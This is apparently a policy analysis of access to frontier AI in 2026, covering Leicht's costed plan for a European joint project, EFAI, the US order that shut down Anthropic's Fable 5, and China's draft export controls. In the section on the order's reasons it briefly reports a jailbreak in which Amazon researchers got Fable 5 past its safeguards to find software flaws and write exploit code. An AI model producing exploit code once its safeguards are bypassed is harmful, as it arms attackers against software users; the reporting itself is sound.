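Leicht (2026) set out a much larger project in *The Moonshot* in June, just after the US government had shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. Leicht meant the essay to be read either as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan is hopeless. Its figures are informed guesses, meant to be right to within an order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
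| 3 million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy, grid improvements and power plants | $13 billion |
| Rented chips and existing supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for early research | $3 billion |
| Payments to win over voters and industries | $80 billion |
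| Total | $486–511 billion |

The chip estimate looks reasonable. Those chips would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost $200 billion to $240 billion at Woodward and Rogoyski's price per gigawatt. Leicht adds a premium because the builders would be inexperienced. The staff estimate of $16 billion a year looks too high, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except computing, including staff. But cutting the staff estimate by two-thirds would lower the total by less than a tenth.

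Leicht assumes the project needs about as much computing as one leading American company has already scheduled. At the prices in the table, that would cost $69 billion to $75 billion a year, compared with $103 billion a year for Anthropic's five largest deals at full delivery. A project with few customers could manage with less computing. If the American companies keep adding orders, as Leicht expects, the project would need more.

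An earlier proposal, *Building CERN for AI* from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, was much cheaper. It estimates that a joint laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That averages roughly €10 billion to €12 billion a year, only slightly more than Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter.

Leicht's $125 billion a year is about half a per cent of the combined annual output of the European Union, Canada and Australia, the most likely members. Countries have borrowed on this scale before, and the governments would own a company that might become very valuable. The obstacle is therefore more political than financial, because cabinets would have to risk public money on a technology that many of them still consider speculative.

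Abecassis and colleagues hope to spend less by betting on new methods that don't depend on matching the leaders' scale. Leicht thinks such bets are worth some money but unlikely to be enough, because a company with more chips and researchers would probably find a better method first. Kaplan's account of Anthropic partly supports both views. Better methods have contributed more than bigger training runs, but Anthropic needed an enormous number of experiments to find them.

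### Whether Washington and voters would allow it

The Oxford blueprint depends on American goodwill more than its talk of sovereignty suggests. According to two of its notes, getting enough computing power means using American chips in practice, and the plan assumes continued access to them. The gigafactories have the same problem, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

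Leicht expects Washington to interfere once it takes the project seriously. An export ban on chips would be easy to impose because one American company dominates the supply. The United States could also tempt individual members to leave, for example by offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and wants members to commit most of their money and infrastructure irreversibly.

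Leicht's answer to a chip ban is a "coercion shield". If Washington cut off chip exports, the members would withhold things that American AI companies need, above all the machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. Leicht calls this plan highly risky, and it has two other weaknesses. The members could withhold memory chips only if East Asian countries such as South Korea joined, which Leicht doesn't expect. The ban would also do its damage sooner than the retaliation, because it would stop a half-built project almost at once, while chip factories that already had ASML's machines could keep producing for some time.

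Voters could end the project even if the United States did not try to stop it. Leicht allows about two years between launch and a frontier model, during which governments would be spending heavily with little to show for it, and AI might be getting less popular. The $80 billion in the table would go to energy subsidies, direct payments to people the project harms, and money for regions that host data centres. Leicht calls these payments bribes. They are the least certain item in the estimate, because nobody knows how much money it would take to keep the public patient.

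### What happens if the project falls short

Abecassis and colleagues say a partnership would still bring back researchers, build datasets and teach governments how to use AI even if it never reached the frontier. But they accept that only models competitive with the frontier would protect members from dependence and weakness.

Leicht sees little point in a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind. If Washington blocks foreign access to the best models, the follower can't study or distil them and falls further back, and if it doesn't, countries can buy them. This argument leaves out intermediate cases, such as American companies selling their models abroad after a delay, or Washington cutting off some countries and not others. Chinese developers have been about seven months behind on average and still give their country a supply that Washington can't switch off. Leicht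 accepts that followers weaken American bargaining power and offer secure models for uses that don't need the very best. Leicht would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, for far less than $500 billion.

Leicht concludes that no government will pay for the full project, and that deals to import American models are the better option for now.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), names seven countries as founders of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI): Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They and the European Commission plan to combine public computing and private investment in a new research laboratory.

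The Élysée puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. The founding partners include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, and part of their contribution is computing time and engineering help rather than cash. The seven governments are also studying whether to provide 100 million hours a year of computing time for five years on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

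If those were H100 hours at 40 per cent utilisation and all went into one training run, the run would reach:

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

So a year's allocation would be enough for one training run above California's threshold for a frontier model. The allocation equals about 11,400 chips running all year, worth $225 million to $265 million at the rents used earlier. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in two and a half days. If a newcomer needs five times as much computing in total as its final run uses, a model with a final run of 10^26 operations would take nearly three and a half years of the allocation.

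The type of chip matters too. The same hours would give roughly 5 × 10^25 operations on A100s, which are about a third as fast, and about 2 × 10^26 on B200s at the speed SK Telecom achieved. Europe's public computers use several kinds of chip. Lilly (2026) reports in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* that the next large one, in Finland, will use AMD's.

A large training run would also need the computing hours in one place. Germany's Jupiter computer has 24,000 chips, and a run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of them for about four months if each were as fast as an H100. The founders haven't said which sites will provide the hours or how they will divide them among the countries. Libnanews points out that the value of the hours depends on whether researchers can use enough chips together. The laboratory also intends to split its computing among several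 projects.

It is doubtful that the laboratory will train frontier language models. Its stated research aims are models of the physical world, which predict, for example, how a scene will change after a robot moves something, as well as new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describes the task as technology that goes beyond today's large language models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, however, describes a joint laboratory "to work on frontier AI models" and reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

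The original plan sounded closer to a frontier developer. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* quotes the aim of the project, then called the European Frontier AI Initiative, as being to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI", with a launch in the first quarter of 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reports that an internal document in February listed reinforcement learning, AI agents and world models among the likely research bets. The project has since dropped "frontier" from its name, and its schedule has slipped by more than a year. The future director could still choose to train a general-purpose model, but the founders have announced nothing that commits the laboratory to doing so. For now EFAI is a research institute and does not give Europe a frontier developer.

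A separate European project does aim to train a large language model. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The Commission calls it a frontier model. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* puts the consortium's prize at up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of the EU's 12 shared supercomputers for a year. Even if all 12 were as large as Jupiter, the full prize would allow a training run of just under 10^26 operations.

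### The eight companies' pledge

At the same Paris summit, eight large European companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) signed a declaration promising to work together on AI. Six national leaders also signed it.

Mistral and ASML plan to develop European computing capacity to "power cutting-edge AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI* describes this as a European cloud provider large enough to train advanced models. This part of the pledge is the most relevant to frontier AI because a joint developer could rent machines from a European owner, although the chips would probably still be American. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML want to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots, not for training language models. Other projects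 would use AI in factories, vehicle testing and aircraft design.

The French presidency estimates that the projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's output by 2030–2035, but the companies have not promised that amount. According to TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*, they have not yet settled how to fund the projects or carry them out. None of the projects described so far is a jointly owned general-purpose model.

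### Who would control a shared model

Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide how to make the model available. The members could license it, have a central organisation run it, release it openly, or combine these. Their choice would determine how much independence each member got for its money.

| Arrangement | Could a member lose the current model? | Could outsiders use it? |
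|---|---|---|
| A central organisation runs it for everyone | Yes, by a vote or by order of the country that hosts the machines | If the organisation agrees |
| Each member has its own copy | Hardly, if it has enough chips | If the licence lets members offer it |
| Open release | No, once it has downloaded the weights | Anyone with suitable machines |

Running the model centrally keeps the weights in few places and makes it easy to charge for use. But a member that fell out with the others, or with the host country, could lose access much as a foreign customer of Anthropic could. If each member had its own copy, a member in such a dispute would lose only future models. It could keep running its existing model, which would slowly go out of date.

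Storing copies of the model's weights at several sites would make them harder to protect. Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site. With eight sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99^8, or nearly 8 per cent. The most careless member would in effect set the level of security for everybody.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that joint ownership would spread the technology more widely, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding it. Whether it would depends on the voting rule. If each member may supply the model to its allies or its own companies, keeping it from outsiders requires all of them to agree. But one member can block any supply deal that needs unanimous approval, and under that rule a shared model could reach fewer people than one owned by a single country.

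Leicht would allow two classes of participant. Core members would have votes, and other countries could pay to join a lower tier with guaranteed access but without full voting rights. This would keep decisions quick, but the paying countries would still depend on one or more foreign governments.

A consortium of the participating states will own EFAI's laboratory, a non-profit European company, and other countries can join. The founders want open science and also hope start-ups will commercialise the results. They have not yet said under what licence the laboratory will publish its models, or whether it will publish the weights.

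## How access to frontier models is given and withdrawn

Full access to a model means being allowed to use it, being able to afford it, getting enough capacity, being free to modify it, and being able to rely on it staying available. Hardly any users have all five. For customers of the American developers, continued availability is the least certain. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models worldwide within hours, and ordinary users waited 19 days to get one of them back. China's draft rules, by contrast, would let foreigners keep using Chinese models online but require a company to get a licence before giving them copies of its most advanced models.

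### What access consists of

A user may be able to afford a model and still not be allowed to use it. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the strongest version, Sol, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. At those prices, having it read a 100,000-token report and write a 10,000-token answer costs 80 cents. Almost any business could pay that. But for nearly two weeks, OpenAI sold the model only to a small group of partners known to the US government.

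Developers also ration capacity because they have too few chips to meet demand. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model on 1 July, it let most subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then charged for it separately (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Subscribers who had permission to use the model and had paid could still run out midweek.

Users generally need a model's weights to modify it freely, and the licence may still set limits (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The owner of a closed model can change it without asking customers. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request, and Anthropic passed blocked requests to an older model. The company admitted that the classifier would block more harmless coding requests than before. Within days, some users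 complained that Fable 5 had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Model weights that are free to download can still be expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in four bits. The weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips, and processing text requires more. Renting 18 chips for a year at the prices used earlier would cost $350,000 to $420,000. A small company can instead pay a host to run the model, but it then depends on that host.

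Reliability is the hardest part of access to judge in advance. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off on 12 June, so even a customer with permission, an acceptable price and enough capacity could have used it for only three days.

### What developers withhold on their own

Developers decide which countries to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services only in countries on their published lists, and mainland China is on neither. A Chinese company could get around such a list through a foreign subsidiary, so in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, wherever they are based. Some sellers evade the restrictions by offering access to Claude through foreign proxies.

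They also cut off particular customers because of how those customers use a model. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, to train on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. Moonshot denies that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation.

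In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few chosen users first, and may never release it more widely. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software for weaknesses. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It favoured those that run critical services or maintain widely used software, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said it could not offer such a model to the public until it had better safeguards against misuse.

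Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the Financial Times's partial list of countries: eight in Europe, including Germany, France and Spain, plus Canada, Japan, India, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. All are friendly to the United States, and all but India are rich. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But Anthropic was admitting individual organisations rather than whole countries, so a power company in Spain might have the model while its neighbours could not buy access.

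### The American order of June 2026

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

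#### The letter and the shutdown

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order also covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

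Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company apologised to customers, called the order a misunderstanding and said its other models would stay available. A developer that checked nationality when people signed up could comply by cutting off only foreigners. Such an order would then be much easier for Washington to give, because Americans would keep their access.

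#### The reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he gave no details. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found that, with the right prompts, the model would identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

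Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. If that is right, a foreign intelligence service could use a Chinese model to get anything the order withheld. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported its position in an open letter that weekend. The government may have feared that the known trick would lead to worse ones, though it did not say so publicly.

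Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme hawkishness. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release. These explanations could all be true, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

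#### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for exports that wouldn't otherwise require one. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But a letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

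*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, a power it had apparently never used before. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

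Mayer Brown sees weaknesses in how the letter defines both the product and an export. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights or source code, whereas this letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. It also treated use through an API as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for barring Canadians. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported capabilities gave factual grounds for worry about foreign intelligence services.

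Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it, so the doubts about its legality did not help users in the meantime.

#### The partial release and GPT-5.6

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic restored the model for a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable.

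That same day OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, although no order required it to. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, it wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and partners abroad. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

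OpenAI's case may be more relevant to the future than Anthropic's. When a company agrees to a request, its customers have no order to challenge in court, and OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose its best product.

#### The withdrawal and what Anthropic promised

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

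Anthropic says it will also give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It has committed to sharing its threat reports before publishing them, setting aside significant computing power for government testing and research, and helping to write a voluntary industry standard. It had also trained the new classifier, which it says blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found.

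The dispute over one jailbreak therefore led to a lasting arrangement for future models, and the published commitments guarantee nothing to foreign customers. On 30 June, four days after American Glasswing partners regained access to Mythos 5, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on extending it to foreign partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI.

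### China's draft rules of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, when the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the US business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

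#### Which models need a licence

Under the draft, a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions: 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten. The licence would cover the model's weights, source code and architecture, as well as the techniques for training it and running it efficiently.

The draft would also restrict exports of models based on their training data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a ban on exporting models trained on China's "core data" and a licence requirement for those trained on "important data". Important data is, broadly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Even a small model trained on it could need a licence. But JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by a Beijing law firm, describes an exception for models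 that use very little such data (up to 0.1 per cent) and meet several other conditions, and another for data the public can lawfully obtain. The draft would also ban exports of AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical systems.

The ministry said its main reason was security, because criminals or other hostile groups could use such tools to attack infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. It said the rules were not aimed at any country. Commercial motives are also plausible, since the draft covers chip design and computing clusters as well as models, and the same announcement restricts solar and biomedical technology, where Chinese companies are strong. The thresholds may move, since the ministry promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

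#### What stays free

China's proposed export controls would not cover foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an API, an app, a website or other online software, even if the model is restricted. They also would not cover a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, which would be automatic in lower-risk cases such as the developer's own overseas cloud. 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote the commerce ministry's explanation of the proposal in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

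The draft's rules are looser still for published technology, exempting anything already public through open release or academic papers. If a developer wants to publish a restricted model, the ministry promises an automatic licence, granted more or less on application. It also promises extra help for exports that support cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a country's diplomatic choices could affect how easily it gets Chinese technology.

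Even with automatic licensing, a developer that now publishes models whenever it likes would have to apply first, and the ministry could refuse. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

#### The registration that already applies

The catalogue is only a draft, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final version comes into force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and must also register exports they had already begun. The requirement covers selling a technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, letting a foreigner take control of its owner, and anything else the commerce ministry later specifies (商务部, 2026). ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system, and thinks Beijing wants better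 data before it decides what to license.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to publish their models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the clearance concerned the transfer of the technology, which the authorities distinguish from letting people use it online. Foreigners had already been using DeepSeek's models for years, so the clearance did not open a new market.

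The announcement also suggests that registration is more than a formality. JT&N stresses that registering an export differs from getting a licence for it, but the CCTV-linked account described companies obtaining rights by registering. If developers also believe that registration grants rights, the ministry already has some control over releases without a final rule. DeepSeek had no model above two trillion parameters in October, and no Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, so DeepSeek may have registered because of a top-ten ranking or as a precaution.

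#### Since comments closed

The public could comment until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. On 30 November, China announced separate controls on some legged robots and their software, to take effect on 29 December, according to 联合早报's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制*. These controls do not affect general-purpose models.

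Some developers became more cautious before any rule was final. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. The draft rule may not be the only cause, since Tencent's chief AI scientist also spoke of models becoming able to do real harm.

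### What each government can stop

| | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only | Any Chinese model that meets one of the tests |
| Foreigners' use online | Needed a licence | Exempt |
| Installing the model on servers abroad | Needed a licence | Would need a licence, automatic in some cases |
| Weights already public | There were none | Exempt |
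| Status in early December 2026 | Withdrawn on 30 June | Still a draft, but registration applies |

The American and Chinese governments have each focused on controlling what their own companies mostly provide. American developers sell access to closed models, so the US government can end access by stopping a service. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, so China's rules cover the transfer of weights and know-how.

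China's exemption for online use should give foreign customers only limited reassurance, because it exempts them only from this catalogue. Beijing has legal authority over every Chinese developer and could order one to block foreign users by some other route, much as Washington used a power that nobody expected to cover an API. Chinese services have not yet had a shutdown like Anthropic's.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This limits China a great deal but hardly affects the United States, whose strongest models are currently closed. The exemption for published technology partly reflects this limit, since a licence requirement would be impossible to enforce on files that thousands of people already hold. Beijing can still stop a developer from publishing its next model, licensing it to a foreign company or helping foreign customers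 install it.

Other governments can also interfere. Many foreigners run Chinese models on American clouds such as Amazon's, which the US government regulates. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would treat Chinese models in the US market if they had equally dangerous capabilities and fewer safeguards. A downloaded copy is safest on machines the user owns, in a country whose government allows it.

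## Whether more builders would widen access

The arrival of Chinese developers has already widened access. They publish models that trail the best by roughly four to eight months, sell them cheaply and reach countries that American companies don't serve. But the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries has not narrowed, and Alibaba, which develops the world's most downloaded open-weight models, no longer reliably publishes its best model.

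The claim that another builder would widen access depends on four premises:

1. The newcomer's model is a close substitute for the best one.
2. The newcomer decides whether to sell or withhold it independently of the other suppliers.
3. The newcomer offers it widely and cheaply.
4. Users have the machines and skills to switch to it.

All four conditions have to hold at least partly. A free model is no use to a clinic without reliable internet, and a model's quality doesn't matter in a country its owner refuses to serve.

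China's rise is the nearest thing to an experiment, because Alibaba and DeepSeek first came close to the frontier in 2024. But nobody can observe what would have happened since then without them, and few newcomers would have China's home market or supply of engineers.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between them and the best closed models is a fair measure of how good a substitute China has offered.

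| Test | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, overall capability, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

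The first figure is Epoch AI's average for the leading open-weight models, and the last two come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, gives a lag of six months, because Zhipu's model came out in June 2026 and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

The four-month figure may understate the gap. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, close to CAISI's results.

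*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that a single number hides which abilities the open models have matched. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro support this. GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on graduate-level science questions and DeepSeek's model scored 90. On one set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 100 and 97. But on an unpublished CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek's model 44. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Switching between the two models would probably affect a software company much more than a student.

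The gap is also large in computer security. In July, British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). But the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A hospital that wants to test its own network without a special arrangement with an American developer would get a more restricted model than the one tested, so the practical gap for that hospital is smaller than the measured one.

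### When suppliers refuse the same customers

If each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to serve a given country in any year, the chance that both refuse is 10 per cent multiplied by the chance that the second refuses given that the first has.

| When the first supplier refuses, the second also refuses | Chance that both refuse |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 10% of the time (independent decisions) | 10% × 10% = 1% |
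| Half the time | 10% × 50% = 5% |
| Always | 10% × 100% = 10% |

Adding suppliers doesn't help a country if their refusals always coincide. If each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, a country with ten of them would still have a 10 per cent chance of losing every source. With two suppliers that decide independently, the chance would be 1 per cent.

When American companies stay out of a country for political reasons, Chinese companies have tended to enter, so the top row of the table describes these cases better than independence does. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. In these countries, American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology.

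A new European developer would probably refuse to serve Russia, as the American companies do, but it might well serve Cuba. It would be most valuable to countries that are on good terms with Europe but lose access to American models because of a US government order, as many did in June 2026.

Developers are more likely to withhold the same things when the reason is danger. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and Ding and Anderson report that by November Chinese developers were removing offensive cyber functions from their own models. A third developer with the same worries would probably do the same. This weakens the argument for more builders where it matters most, because the most capable models are both the most dangerous and the ones for which people most need a second source.

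Customers' own governments and employers can also block access to a model. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it, according to AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Such limits may leave a German ministry unable to use DeepSeek as a second supplier.

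### What comparable models cost

Chinese models look much cheaper than the American flagships. Axios reports that Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8 and beat it in Arena's text ranking. *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026) puts the international price of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 40 per cent of Claude Opus 5's for input and 24 per cent for output. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so those percentages imply $5 and $25 for Opus 5. Reading a 100,000-token report and writing a 10,000-token answer would cost 26 cents with Qwen3.8-Max and 75 cents with Opus 5.

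Such comparisons exaggerate the saving because the cheaper model is often less capable, and a model with a low price per token can still cost more if it needs more tokens to finish a job. CAISI tried to correct for both problems by comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price, and calculating what each cost on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive across all seven.

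Much of what customers save by choosing a Chinese model over an American flagship therefore comes from accepting less capability, which American companies also sell at a discount. Chinese models are still cheaper at the same capability, but the difference is smaller and depends on the task. Competition from China may also have forced American developers to charge less for their small models. If so, Chinese developers have widened access even for people who have never used their products, but a comparison of today's prices can't measure that effect.

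### Why Chinese developers publish weights, and why some have stopped

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives several reasons why Chinese companies publish their best work. After DeepSeek's success, start-ups saw that an open release brings attention, which helps them raise money and hire. They have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next model, but other companies can serve a model once its weights are public. People who build on Alibaba's models may later buy its cloud services. Open releases also give Beijing influence and put pressure on the high prices of its American rivals.

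None of this is charity, and the incentives can change. Alibaba's record is the clearest example:

| Date | Alibaba's decision |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Releases Qwen3-Max, its first major model without weights |
| April 2026 | Releases three closed models within three days |
| August 2026 | Publishes the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters |
| November 2026 | Releases Qwen4-Max without weights and promises smaller open versions |

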